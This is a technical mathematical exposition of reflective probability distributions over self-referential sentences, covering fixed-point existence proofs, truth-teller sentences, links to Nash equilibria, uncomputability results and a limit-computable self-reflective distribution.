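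For a table p in A_F, consider all ℚ in A that give probability 1 to "a < P('φ') < b" whenever φ is in F and a < p(φ) < b. Let f_F(p) be the set of their tables on F. This map satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's theorem:

- f_F(p) is non-empty. The table p belongs to some ℙ in A, and any member of f(ℙ) meets the requirements on ℚ.
- f_F(p) is convex, because a mixture of two distributions that meet the requirements also meets them, and its table is the same mixture of their tables.
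- The graph of f_F is closed. Suppose tables pₖ converge to p, and tables qₖ in f_F(pₖ) converge to q. Each qₖ is the table of some suitable ℚₖ in A, and a subsequence of the ℚₖ converges to some ℚ in A, whose table is q. This ℚ meets the requirements for p, by the same argument as for the graph of f.

The last argument needs the compactness of A, even though the tables are finite. The reflection statements about sentences in F may lie outside F, so the tables alone do not determine the probabilities of those statements.

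Kakutani's theorem gives a table p that lies in f_F(p). By the definition of f_F, p is the table of some ℚ in A that gives probability 1 to all its own reflection statements about sentences in F. We call such a ℚ reflective on F.

For instance, let F contain two sentences α and β, where β is "P('α') < 1/2" and T proves α equivalent to "P('β') > 1/2". (The diagonal lemma provides α.) A table consists of two numbers, so f_F acts on a square. The next value of α is 1 if β's probability is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below. The next value of β is 1 if α's probability is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above. If we write the value of α first, applying f_F repeatedly takes (1, 0) to (0, 0), then to (0, 1), (1, 1) and back to (1, 0). The only fixed point is (1/2, 1/2), where f_F allows every table in the square.

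The same map describes matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The map sends the players' probabilities of choosing heads to their best replies. At the fixed point, which is the game's equilibrium, both choose heads with probability 1/2. Tu and colleagues note that John Nash proved his general theorem on such equilibria in one page by treating them as fixed points of this kind.

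To get from finite sets of sentences to all sentences, let S_F be the set of members of A that are reflective on F. We have just seen that S_F is non-empty. The argument that the graph of f is closed also shows that S_F is closed, if we restrict it to sentences in F and set each output equal to its input.

Any finite number of the sets S_F have a common member, because a distribution that is reflective on the union of several finite sets of sentences is reflective on each of them. By compactness, all the sets S_F have a common member. To see this with a sequence, for each n we can choose a ℙₙ that is reflective on φ₁, …, φₙ. Some subsequence converges to a ℙ in A. For any fixed m, all terms of the subsequence with n ≥ m are reflective on φ₁, …, φₘ, and so is their limit ℙ. This holds for every m, so ℙ is reflective on every sentence of L'.

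## What the fixed points look like

The fixed-point theorem guarantees that A contains a reflective distribution, but it does not determine how many there are or which probabilities they assign. Some self-referential sentences can have only one probability. For instance, the sentence G equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3" must have probability 0.3. Other sentences have several possible probabilities, and some can have any probability from 0 to 1.

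### A pair with one solution

Let G₂ be the sentence "P('G₁') ≥ 1/2", where T proves G₁ equivalent to "P('G₂') < 1/2". G₁ and G₂ are the earlier pair α and β with one > changed to ≥. The map f acts on both pairs the same way, so G₁ and G₂ must each have probability 1/2, like the players' choices in matching pennies.

If we change G₁ to be equivalent to "P('G₂') ≥ 1/2", the pair corresponds to a game in which both players win when their coins match. That game has three equilibria: both always choose heads, both always choose tails, or both choose at random with equal chances. The changed pair also has three solutions, in which the probabilities are both 1, both 0 or both 1/2.

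A commenter under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* proposed a general version of this correspondence. Each player is an agent that uses P to calculate each action's expected payoff against the other players' choices, and takes the action with the highest. The commenter argued that these choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The commenter also believed that every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective distribution, but had not yet worked through the proof carefully. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) based classical game theory on a related object, a randomized oracle that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. The proof that such an oracle exists also uses the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem.

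### A sentence with three possible values

A single sentence can also have three solutions. Let T prove H equivalent to "P('H') ≥ 1/2". If ℙ(H) is above 1/2, every member of f(ℙ) gives H probability 1, and if it is below 1/2, every member gives H probability 0. If it is exactly 1/2, the members of f(ℙ) give H every probability from 0 to 1, for the same reason as with G at 0.3. So at a fixed point, ℙ(H) can only be 0, 1/2 or 1.

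Applying f repeatedly affects H differently from G. If ℙ(H) starts at 0.6, it moves to 1 at the next step, while a start at 0.4 leads to 0, and in both cases it then stays there. The value 1/2 is also a fixed point, but starting even slightly above or below it leads to 1 or 0.

qmaurmann studied such sentences under the name "truth-teller", with an arbitrary rational threshold a between 0 and 1, and found that reflection excludes every value except 0, a and 1. Beyond that, the post concludes, reflection "can't obviously narrow things down any more".

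This calculation excludes other values but doesn't show that 0, 1/2 and 1 all occur, because a reflective distribution must also give suitable probabilities to every other sentence of L', and those probabilities might conflict with one of the three values.

### From one value to a whole distribution

We can apply the fixed-point theorem to a part of A. Let B be a non-empty, closed, convex subset of A, and suppose that for every ℙ in B, at least one member of f(ℙ) is also in B. Then B contains a reflective distribution. To prove this, we map each ℙ in B to the set of members of f(ℙ) that lie in B. This set is non-empty by assumption, and it is convex because f(ℙ) and B are both convex. The map's graph is closed because the graph of f and the set B are both closed. B is compact because it is a closed subset of A, so the map has a fixed point, which is a reflective distribution in B.

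Let B be the set of all ℙ in A with ℙ(H) = v, where v is 0, 1/2 or 1. This set is closed and convex because the condition only fixes one coordinate of ℙ. It is also non-empty. H is false if P is interpreted as the constant function 0 and true if P is interpreted as the constant function 1. The corresponding point masses give H probabilities 0 and 1, and their equal mixture gives it 1/2.

We still have to show that f(ℙ) has a member in B:

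- If v = 0, every member of f(ℙ) gives H probability 0, so all of f(ℙ) lies in B.
- If v = 1, every member of f(ℙ) gives H probability 1, so again all of f(ℙ) lies in B.
- If v = 1/2, f(ℙ) contains one point mass for which H is true and another for which H is false, and their equal mixture lies in B.

So there are reflective distributions with ℙ(H) = 0, with ℙ(H) = 1/2 and with ℙ(H) = 1. The same argument fails for v = 0.7, as it should, because every member of f(ℙ) would give H probability 1, so none would lie in B.

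### An attempt to use Löb's theorem

qmaurmann had hoped to single out one of the three values with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. In its full form, Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if θ is provable, then θ", then T proves θ. It follows that a sentence that T proves equivalent to its own provability is itself provable. A probabilistic analogue might show that H has probability 1.

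Löb's proof resembles an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", from which one can seemingly deduce that Santa Claus exists. For the probabilistic version, qmaurmann takes any sentence θ and a sentence K that T proves equivalent to "if P('K') > 0, then P('θ') = 1". The argument then begins as Löb's does:

1. Suppose ℙ(K) > 0. By reflection, "P('K') > 0" has probability 1.
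2. In every complete theory that contains T, K and "P('K') > 0", the sentence "P('θ') = 1" also holds. So "P('θ') = 1" has positive probability.
3. By the near-converse of reflection, ℙ(θ) = 1.

This proves that if ℙ(K) > 0, then ℙ(θ) = 1, which is the condition in K with ℙ in place of P. The corresponding step in Löb's proof yields K, and then θ. That step fails here because the condition is equivalent to "P('K') ≤ 0 or P('θ') = 1", which depends on exact values, and reflection only determines P up to an infinitesimal.

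If ℙ(θ) is below 1, step 3 shows that ℙ(K) is 0. The condition is then true of ℙ, since ℙ(K) is not positive, but ℙ assigns probability 0 to the sentence that expresses this condition about P. qmaurmann also tried replacing the exact values with thresholds such as ε and 1 − δ, but this didn't help because step 1 needs a strict inequality for P('K') and the step after 3 needs a non-strict one.

The post leaves open whether another argument could narrow down the values for truth-tellers. No argument can do so from the theorem's conditions alone, because all three distributions constructed above satisfy those conditions. For a general threshold a, the same construction gives truth-tellers the values 0, a and 1.

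### How much reflection leaves open

If T leaves a sentence of L undecided, there is more than one reflective distribution. H shows that there is more than one even if T settles every sentence of L, as it does when T consists of all the true sentences of arithmetic.

There are also as many reflective distributions as real numbers. For each n = 2, 3, 4, …, let T prove Hₙ equivalent to "P('Hₙ') ≥ 1/n", and choose a value vₙ of 0 or 1. Let B be the set of all ℙ in A that give every Hₙ its chosen value. Finite tables can give P the chosen values at any finite number of these sentences, so B is non-empty by compactness. Reflection preserves each 0 and 1, so f(ℙ) lies entirely in B for every ℙ in B. Each infinite sequence of choices therefore gives at least one reflective distribution, and different sequences give different distributions.

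We have already seen that mixing two different reflective distributions never gives a reflective one. For example, suppose ℙ₀ and ℙ₁ are reflective, with ℙ₀(H) = 0 and ℙ₁(H) = 1, and we mix them with weights 3/4 and 1/4. The mixture is coherent and gives H probability 1/4, so to be reflective it would have to give "0.2 < P('H') < 0.3" probability 1. But it gives that sentence probability 0, because ℙ₀ gives probability 1 to "P('H') < 0.1" and ℙ₁ gives probability 1 to "P('H') > 0.9". With equal weights, the mixture gives H probability 1/2, which is one of the three values possible for a reflective distribution, but it is still not reflective because it gives "0.4 < P('H') < 0.6" probability 0.

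The set of reflective distributions is nevertheless closed, and *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* uses this to choose a least one.

Some sentences can have any probability. Let T prove M equivalent to "P('M') is a fraction whose denominator, in lowest terms, is even". Every open interval contains fractions with even denominators and fractions with odd ones. So whatever ℙ(M) is, finite tables can make M true or false while satisfying any finite number of reflection statements. Therefore, for every v from 0 to 1, f(ℙ) contains a distribution that gives M probability v. Taking B to be the set of all ℙ in A with ℙ(M) = v, we get a reflective distribution with ℙ(M) = v for each such v.

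Even when two sentences have only one possible probability each, reflection may not determine how they are correlated. G₁ and G₂ both have probability 1/2, but the probability of "G₁ and G₂" can be any number q from 0 to 1/2. The reason is that finite tables can put P('G₁') and P('G₂') independently at 1/2 or slightly below it, so all four combinations of truth values are possible. We can mix the four point masses with these weights:

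| Combination | Weight |
|---|---|
| G₁ and G₂ | q |
| G₁ and not G₂ | 1/2 − q |
| not G₁ and G₂ | 1/2 − q |
| neither | q |

Each of the two sentences then has probability 1/2, and restricting A to distributions with these values gives a reflective distribution for each q. The comparison with matching pennies is therefore incomplete, because the players choose independently (q = 1/4), while in a reflective distribution G₁ and G₂ may always agree or always disagree. In *Reflective Oracles*, the fixed point specifies only the separate probabilities of the oracle's answers, so the question of correlation does not arise in the same form.

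This freedom also affects decisions based on P, as another example from the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows. Let G now be equivalent to "P('G') < 0.1", so its probability must be 0.1. An agent can take 5 for certain or a gamble that pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. It gambles if the gamble's expected payoff, conditional on gambling, is above 5. Since G has probability 0.1, one would expect the gamble to be worth 9.

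The agent certainly gambles under one reflective distribution and certainly takes the 5 under another. If D is the sentence "the agent gambles" and ℙ(D) = 0, then "G and D" also has probability 0, and reflection requires only that P give both sentences values closer to 0 than any positive fraction. A finite table can therefore give D a tiny value ε and "G and D" the value 0.6ε. The conditional probability of G is then 0.6, so the gamble is worth only 4 and the agent declines it. The commenter concluded that something beyond coherence and reflection must determine which distribution such an agent should use. Another participant, who had run into similar problems, explained that the reflection statements need not hold conditional on an action the agent never takes.

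### No complete theory has positive probability

Despite this variety, all reflective distributions spread their probability very thinly. In the same discussion, one author guessed that no reflective distribution can give any single model a positive probability. A commenter sketched a proof, which also works for complete theories.

Let ℙ be reflective and let φ be any sentence with positive probability. Choose a rational number p between one third and two thirds of ℙ(φ). By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S such that T proves

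S if and only if (φ and P('φ and S') < p).

The probability of "φ and S" must be exactly p:

1. If it were below p, reflection would make "P('φ and S') < p" certain. S would then hold whenever φ does, so "φ and S" would have the same probability as φ. But ℙ(φ) is greater than p, which is a contradiction.
2. If it were above p, reflection would make "P('φ and S') > p" certain. S would then have probability 0, and so would "φ and S", which is again a contradiction.

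So S splits φ into "φ and S", with probability p, and "φ and not S", with probability ℙ(φ) − p. Both probabilities are less than two thirds of ℙ(φ).

Let C be any complete theory. We start with a tautology, which has probability 1 and belongs to C, and split it in this way. C contains one of the two parts, so we split that part next, and so on. After n splits, C contains a sentence with probability less than (2/3)ⁿ, so C's probability is also below (2/3)ⁿ. Since n can be as large as we like, C has probability 0.

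When ℙ(φ) is rational, we can choose p to be exactly half of it. If we start with a tautology, we can do this at every step, because the probabilities are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. After n rounds of splitting every part, we have 2ⁿ mutually exclusive sentences, each with probability 1/2ⁿ. The same sentences have these probabilities under every reflective distribution. A theory drawn at random from such a distribution therefore contains the results of an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses.

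P('φ') always lies within an infinitesimal of ℙ(φ), so it cannot be uniformly random, although the author who guessed the result had suggested that it might be for some φ. But if we use the results of the coin tosses as binary digits, we get a number that is uniformly random between 0 and 1.

Any countable set of complete theories also has probability 0 by countable additivity, so a reflective distribution must spread its probability over uncountably many theories. In particular, no finite mixture of point masses is reflective, although such mixtures can approximate every member of A arbitrarily closely.

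### Why the proof needs mixtures

Every f(ℙ) contains point masses, which is how we showed that it is non-empty. But no fixed point of f is a point mass, because a point mass assigns probability 1 to a single complete theory.

The map would therefore have no fixed point if we changed it to send each ℙ only to the point masses in f(ℙ). This change would violate only one condition of the fixed-point theorem, the convexity of the image sets.

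A reflective distribution ℙ is a mixture of complete theories, almost all of which describe ℙ correctly. With probability 1, a theory drawn at random from ℙ contains T and every reflection statement of ℙ, so the point mass on that theory belongs to f(ℙ). The point mass describes ℙ correctly but describes itself incorrectly. For the original G, for example, the theory contains "0.29 < P('G') < 0.31", while the point mass on it gives G probability 0 or 1.

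In the models of these theories, P('φ') may differ from ℙ(φ) by an infinitesimal, and for some sentences, such as λ, it must. Rounding each P('φ') to the nearest real number gives back ℙ(φ).

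## Why the proof gives no algorithm and no reflective distribution is computable

When Yudkowsky announced the result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he called the theory "nonconstructive" because it came without an algorithm. No other proof could supply one, because no reflective distribution is computable. This uncomputability comes from coherence and has little to do with fixed points. It is easy to confuse with weaker complaints about the proof, namely that its steps give no instructions for constructing ℙ, that it relies on the axiom of choice, or that it leaves ℙ undetermined.

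### A fixed point without instructions for finding it

Several steps of the proof show that something exists without giving a way to find it. For example, to extract a convergent subsequence, we cut an interval in half and kept a half that contained infinitely many terms. We can't identify such a half by inspecting finitely many terms.

Brouwer's theorem also gives no algorithm for finding a fixed point, and a cleverer proof would not provide one. A real number is computable if an algorithm can output fractions as close to it as we ask. A function is computable if an algorithm can approximate its output as closely as we ask, given good enough approximations to its input.

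In one dimension, every computable function g from the interval [0,1] to itself has a computable fixed point. If g(x) = x for some fraction x, then x is a computable fixed point. If not, we can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval. At each midpoint m, g(m) differs from m, so close enough approximations show which is larger, and we keep the half in which g(x) − x changes sign. A computable fixed point exists in both cases, though we may not know which case applies.

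This is no longer true in two dimensions. In 1963 Orevkov, working in constructive mathematics, built a computable map from the square to itself that moves every computable point. Baigger built one in ordinary computable analysis in 1985. Baigger's map still has fixed points, by Brouwer's theorem, but no algorithm can approximate their coordinates to arbitrary precision.

A connected set in the square can avoid every point with two computable coordinates, which helps explain why the second dimension matters. There is a non-empty closed set S of numbers between 0 and 1 that has no computable members, although an algorithm can list open intervals that together make up everything outside S. The points of the square with at least one coordinate in S form a grid of horizontal and vertical lines, which is connected because every horizontal line crosses every vertical one. No point of the grid has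 two computable coordinates, and a computable map can have all its fixed points on such a grid. On a line, the only connected sets are single points and intervals. Every interval contains fractions, which are computable, and if an algorithm can list open intervals that cover everything except one point, that point is computable too.

These examples show that no algorithm can find a fixed point in every case the general theorem covers, but they do not show that the particular map f lacks computable fixed points. For instance, the fixed point for the sentence G equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3" is 0.3.

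### The axiom of choice

The earlier proof that A is compact avoids the axiom of choice, but other steps of the existence proof make infinitely many selections without giving a rule for them. qmaurmann wrote notes on the draft in 2013 and remarked, when announcing them in *Notes/blog posts on two recent MIRI papers*, that the construction does not truly require the axiom.

The argument uses Gödel's constructible sets. These are the sets one can build in stages, where each stage adds only sets definable from those already built. We can put the constructible sets in order by the stage and the definition that produce them, and this order provides a rule for every selection. The constructible sets therefore satisfy the axiom of choice along with the other usual axioms, even if the universe of all sets does not. The argument then has three steps:

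1. Suppose an algorithm lists the axioms of T. Then T is a constructible set. It is also consistent from the point of view of the constructible sets, because these include the same whole numbers as the full universe and hence the same proofs.
2. Carry out the existence proof among the constructible sets, using choice freely. This gives a constructible function ℙ that is reflective from their point of view.
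3. To check that ℙ is reflective, one only has to go through sentences, proofs and fractions and compare values of ℙ. All of these are the same in the full universe, so ℙ is reflective there too.

If T is an arbitrary consistent theory, we start instead from the sets constructible from T, which also satisfy the axiom of choice. This is called an absoluteness argument because it uses statements that have the same truth value in both universes. A general theorem by Joseph Shoenfield covers far more complicated statements than this one, but qmaurmann had not heard of the theorem and checked this case by hand.

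One can also remove the axiom of choice directly. Whenever the proof selects a distribution from a non-empty closed set, it can take the one with the smallest value at φ₁, breaking ties by the smallest value at φ₂, and so on. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* uses this rule to select a reflective distribution.

The rule also picks out a particular ℙ, which the theorem does not do. The truth-teller H, for instance, can have probability 0, 1/2 or 1, but once we fix the list of sentences, "the least reflective distribution" describes exactly one function. This description doesn't give us an algorithm, because to confirm that a value is the smallest possible, we would have to know that some reflective distribution has it, and there may be no finite calculation that shows this.

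### No coherent distribution is computable

A distribution ℙ is computable if an algorithm can take any sentence φ and any error bound ε > 0 and output a fraction within ε of ℙ(φ). Let T be any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and call a sentence refutable if T proves its negation. Suppose some coherent ℙ that gives T probability 1 were computable. We could then sort sentences as follows.

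Given φ, the algorithm computes a fraction q within 1/4 of ℙ(φ), then answers "yes" if q is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. If T proves φ, then ℙ(φ) = 1, so q is at least 3/4 and the answer is "yes". If T refutes φ, then ℙ(φ) = 0, so q is at most 1/4 and the answer is "no". If T leaves φ undecided, the algorithm may give either answer, but it always stops.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* gives a slightly different form of the same argument, in which one keeps narrowing the interval around ℙ(φ) until it excludes either 0 or 1.

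No algorithm can separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones in this way. To see why, write the algorithm as a formula of arithmetic and use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence D such that T proves

D if and only if the algorithm answers "no" to 'D'.

The algorithm stops on D after finitely many steps, and basic arithmetic can verify any finished computation. So there are two cases:

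- If the answer is "yes", T proves that the answer is not "no", and therefore refutes D. But the algorithm answers "no" to every refutable sentence.
- If the answer is "no", T proves that it is "no", and therefore proves D. But the algorithm answers "yes" to every provable sentence.

Both cases are contradictory, so the algorithm doesn't exist and ℙ is not computable.

This proof uses neither reflection nor the infinitesimals in the models of a reflective distribution. It applies to coherent distributions over L, which has no symbol for probability. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post wondered whether the infinitesimals might show that the theorem has no constructive proof, but the obstacle already arises without them.

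Another reader asked in the same discussion whether ℙ could be computable if reflection required less than complete certainty. Someone replied that weakening reflection alone would not help, because the problem comes from the probabilities ℙ must assign to the theorems of T, and added that no computable function can give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a value above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a value below 1/2.

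This last claim is correct for functions that output exact fractions, since comparing the output with 1/2 would separate theorems from refutable sentences, but it fails for functions that we can only approximate. One counterexample is defined by a search through all proofs. Its value at φ is 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ if a proof of φ turns up first at step n, 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ if a refutation does, and 1/2 if neither ever appears. A finite search approximates this value to any precision, so the function is computable, but for an undecided sentence the approximations never show that the value is exactly 1/2. The separation argument therefore needs a gap between the values of theorems and those of refutable sentences. For example, no computable function gives every theorem at least 0.6 and every refutable sentence at most 0.4. Coherence requires the widest possible gap, with theorems at 1 and refutable sentences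 at 0.

A third reader proposed giving probability 1 to all provable sentences, 0 to all refutable ones and 1/2 to the rest. This function has the gap, so it is not computable either. It also fails to be coherent. Suppose T is ZF, the usual set theory without the axiom of choice, and consider these three claims:

- the axiom of choice is false;
- the axiom of choice is true and the continuum hypothesis is false;
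- both are true.

ZF decides none of the three sentences, so each would get probability 1/2, for a total of 3/2. But no two of them can be true together, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

A computable procedure has to give up coherence in the values it outputs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all sentences of a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and refines them over time. Its values at any given time may be incoherent, but they converge to coherent limits. No algorithm can compute, for every sentence, how long to wait until its value is within 1/4 of the limit, because we could then compute every limit to within 1/4, which the separation argument rules out.

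### Approximation from one side

An algorithm can approximate some uncomputable quantities from below by producing a sequence of lower bounds that rise towards the true value. The bounds eventually come as close as we like, but we never learn how close any of them is. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* asks whether a reflective distribution could be approximated in this way, and adds that the idea may be easy to refute.

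No algorithm can approximate a reflectively consistent ℙ from below. Suppose an algorithm could list lower bounds that converge to ℙ(φ) for every φ. Since ℙ(φ) + ℙ(not φ) = 1, a lower bound of 0.28 on ℙ(not φ) is also an upper bound of 0.72 on ℙ(φ). We could therefore list bounds for φ and its negation until the lower and upper bounds on ℙ(φ) were as close together as we wanted. ℙ would then be computable, which is impossible. Approximation from above fails for the same reason.

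To keep lower bounds, we would have to drop the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. If an algorithm lists the axioms of T, we can approximate from below the function that gives 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to all others, by starting every sentence at 0 and raising it to 1 when we find a proof. But this function gives probability 0 to both an undecided sentence and its negation.

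### Recognising a failure of reflection

Although no algorithm can compute a reflective distribution, there is one that can reject every distribution that is not reflective. Suppose again that an algorithm lists the axioms of T, as for Peano arithmetic and ZFC, and that we receive ever better approximations to the values of some ℙ. If ℙ violates one of the required conditions, we will eventually find out:

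- If T contains φ but ℙ(φ) is below 1, we eventually meet φ in the list of axioms, and good enough approximations show that its value is below 1.
- If ℙ gives two equivalent sentences different values, we eventually find a proof of their equivalence, and the approximations separate the two values. Failures of the other coherence conditions show up in similar ways.
- If reflection fails, then a < ℙ(φ) < b for some φ, a and b, but "a < P('φ') < b" has probability below 1. These are all strict inequalities, so good enough approximations confirm them.

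Suppose that ℙ(G) is 0.4, where G is the same sentence as before. Once the approximations show that ℙ(G) is between 0.35 and 0.45, reflection requires the statement "0.35 < P('G') < 0.45" to have probability 1. A search through proofs also shows that T and that statement together refute G. So ℙ either gives that statement a probability below 1 or violates a coherence condition, and a finite calculation shows which.

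A set of distributions is effectively closed if an algorithm can detect in this way every distribution outside it. The reflective distributions form an effectively closed subset of the compact set A, which strengthens the earlier observation that they form a closed set. The further properties below follow from standard facts of computability theory, which the discussions of the draft do not apply in this way.

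### A tree of possible distributions

We can write each value of ℙ in binary and interleave the digits into one infinite sequence that contains every digit of every ℙ(φₙ). The first few digits of the sequence restrict finitely many values to closed intervals. For example, if the first two digits after the point in ℙ(φ₁) are 1 and 0, then ℙ(φ₁) lies between 1/2 and 3/4.

All finite strings of 0s and 1s form a binary tree, in which each string branches into two longer ones. We prune this tree by removing a string of length n if n steps of the search for violations turn up a condition that fails for all values in the string's intervals. An algorithm can do this, and the infinite paths that remain describe exactly the reflective distributions. If a path described a distribution that violated some condition, the condition would also fail for all sufficiently close values, so we would remove some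 string on the path.

The fixed-point theorem guarantees an infinite path, so at least one string of each length survives. We can approximate one reflective distribution by outputting, for each n, the leftmost surviving string of length n, where 0 is to the left of 1. As n grows, the first k digits of the output can only move to the right, so they change at most 2ᵏ − 1 times before they settle. Their final values form the leftmost infinite path, which describes a reflective distribution.

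This distribution is limit-computable, since the procedure revises each digit only finitely often. The separation argument shows that we can't in general compute when the last revision has happened. The whole string only moves to the right, but the approximations to a particular ℙ(φ) can also decrease, because later digits may go back from 1 to 0 when an early digit changes from 0 to 1. The procedure therefore doesn't contradict the impossibility of approximation from below.

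In 1972 Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved a sharper result, the low basis theorem, which states that every infinite computable binary tree has an infinite path that is low. A path is low if deciding whether programs that can look up its digits halt is no harder than the ordinary halting problem, which is deciding whether programs without such help halt.

The proof takes the programs that can look up digits of the path and considers them one at a time, possibly pruning the tree at each step. For each program, it considers the surviving strings on which the program has not halted within as many steps as the string has digits. If there are infinitely many, the proof keeps only those strings, so the program never halts on any remaining path. If there are finitely many, it leaves the tree unchanged, because the program halts on every remaining path. An oracle for the halting problem can determine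 which case holds, since a search for a length at which no such string survives stops exactly when there are finitely many. For each k, one of the programs halts exactly if the kth digit is 1, so the procedure also determines every digit of the path.

Applying the theorem to our tree gives a reflective distribution that is limit-computable and does not solve the halting problem. If a low path did solve it, programs that can look up the path's digits would be as powerful as programs with a halting oracle. The halting problem for such programs is strictly harder than the ordinary one, so the path would not be low.

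Neither of these distributions has to assign accurate probabilities to statements about the procedure that defines it. Their reflection property is stated in terms of the symbol P, and a distribution that reflects on its own defining formula requires a further construction.

### The values that an algorithm can find

The tree also shows that ℙ(φ) can be uncomputable only when reflective distributions disagree on it. If every reflective distribution gives φ the same probability, we can compute that probability to any precision by pruning the tree until all the surviving strings agree on ℙ(φ) that closely. If they never did, infinitely many strings would survive with values bounded away from the common one, and by compactness some reflective distribution would give φ a different probability.

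The algorithm therefore finds 0.3 for G, 1/2 for the sentences that correspond to matching pennies, 1 for every theorem of T and 0 for every refutable sentence. It never settles on a value for H, because strings with values near 0, 1/2 and 1 remain at every length. The same happens with any sentence of L that T leaves undecided.

If there were only one reflective distribution, the algorithm would compute all its values. No reflective distribution is computable, so there must be more than one, at least when T is computably axiomatised and includes basic arithmetic. This is a second proof that the solution is not unique. The difficulty is therefore in choosing the probabilities that reflection does not determine, rather than in calculating those it does. The choices must all fit together, but we don't know in advance which ones will turn out to be impossible.

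### From coherence to reflection

An oracle for the halting problem is more than we need for making these choices. A completion of Peano arithmetic, that is, a complete theory that contains it, is enough. Suppose we can look up which sentences belong to such a completion, and that we have reached a string s in the pruned tree with infinitely many surviving extensions. We must decide whether to add 0 or 1. Look up the sentence

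"At some length, no surviving string begins with s0, but some surviving string begins with s1."

If the completion contains this sentence, add 1, and otherwise add 0. This never leads into a part of the tree that dies out:

- If only the part above s0 dies out, a finite calculation confirms the sentence. Peano arithmetic proves it, so the completion contains it and we add 1.
- If only the part above s1 dies out, a finite calculation shows that some string beginning with s0 survives for at least as long. Peano arithmetic refutes the sentence, so the completion does not contain it and we add 0.
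- If neither part dies out, both digits are safe.

By repeating this step, we compute an infinite path and hence a reflective distribution. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* similarly notes that, for its own construction, a definable completion of a suitable theory is enough to compute a distribution that reflects on the definition.

We can get a completion from any member ℙ of A, reflective or not, by making the draft's random process deterministic. At each step, at least one of the two choices keeps the probability of the whole conjunction positive. We approximate both probabilities until we know that one is positive, then make the corresponding choice. The result is a complete theory that contains T.

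If T includes Peano arithmetic and an algorithm lists its axioms, we can therefore compute a reflective distribution from any coherent one that gives T probability 1. We could even start from the distribution that gives probability 1 to "P('0 = 0') = 17". The algorithm would use it only to get a completion of arithmetic, then follow that completion through the tree to a different distribution that is accurate about itself. So for such theories, computing a reflective distribution requires no stronger an oracle than computing a coherent one.

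For theories without a computable list of axioms, coherence alone may make ℙ much harder to compute. If T consists of all true sentences of arithmetic, any coherent ℙ that gives T probability 1 assigns 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, so approximating each value to within 1/4 is enough to determine which are true. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences, so no such ℙ is even limit-computable.

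## A limit-computable distribution that reflects on its own definition

Every reflective distribution discussed so far is accurate about P, a new symbol that T has no axioms about. The reader who suspected the 2013 draft of bringing in a metalanguage also objected that the theorem doesn't show that L can define ℙ. The reader argued that reflection is a very weak condition without the requirement that L can define ℙ.

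Extending reflection to all sentences of L' doesn't fully answer this objection, because Tarski's theorem also limits what a language can define with its own formulas. A closer counterpart to that theorem would replace P with a formula of L. The limit-computable distributions from the pruned tree have defining formulas but, as noted earlier, need not assign accurate probabilities to statements about those formulas.

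Christiano therefore asked for a distribution that is reflective about its own defining formula. The 2015 post *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs one. Its author shares credit for the results with Sam Eisenstat. Malo (2016), in *2015 in review*, identifies the author as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, then a research associate at MIRI.

### Replacing the symbol with a formula

From here on, distributions assign probabilities to sentences of L only. Let V be a formula of L that defines a function from sentences to real numbers, and write V('φ') for the value it defines at φ. Since V is an ordinary formula, "V('φ') < 1/2" abbreviates an ordinary sentence of L. The function ℙ that V defines should be coherent, give every sentence of T probability 1, and satisfy

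if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < V('φ') < b) = 1,

for every sentence φ of L and all rational a and b.

For any formula V, we can define a map f_V in the same way as f. It sends ℙ to the set of coherent distributions that assign probability 1 to T and to every statement "a < V('φ') < b" for which a < ℙ(φ) < b. The image sets are convex and the graph is closed, by the same arguments as before.

But the image sets may be empty. We could interpret P by any finite table because T had no axioms about it, but we can't choose V's values freely, because its symbols already have a meaning in T. Suppose V defines the function that returns 0 everywhere. Then T proves V('0 = 0') = 0. Every coherent ℙ assigns probability 1 to "0 = 0", so f_V(ℙ) contains only distributions that assign probability 1 to "0.9 < V('0 = 0') < 1.1". T refutes that sentence, so f_V(ℙ) is empty for every ℙ.

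### A formula that T cannot predict

The solution is to choose V so that T cannot rule out any finite part of its behaviour. A behaviour of V is a statement that places finitely many of its values in open intervals with rational ends, such as "0.6 < V('φ₁') < 0.8 and 0.1 < V('φ₂') < 0.3". Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen define V by two steps:

1. Search through all proofs from the axioms of T for a refutation of some behaviour of V. If there is one, take the first. For each sentence that the refuted behaviour mentions, return a number in the given interval, and return 0 for all other sentences.
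2. If there is no such refutation, return the values of the least fixed point of f_V, in the same sense of "least" as before.

V appears in its own definition, but only inside quoted sentences. Step 1 is a search for proofs of sentences that contain V, and step 2 uses the probabilities of such sentences. A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with free variables shows that a formula can refer to itself in this way.

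If T is consistent, step 1 finds nothing. Suppose T did refute some behaviour. Then the search would stop at the first refutation it found, of some behaviour s. This search is a finite computation, so T proves that it ends there and therefore that V has behaviour s. But T also refutes s, so T would be inconsistent.

Benson-Tilsen compares this to the "chicken step" in modal decision theory, which studies idealised agents that choose actions by searching for proofs about those actions. If such an agent finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove in advance that the agent will not take it.

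The rest of the proof follows the earlier one:

- Any finite set of true statements "a < V('φ') < b" about ℙ follows from a single behaviour, obtained by taking the overlap of the intervals for each sentence. T does not refute this behaviour, so the finite set is consistent with T.
- As with f, compactness and a point mass then show that the image sets are non-empty.
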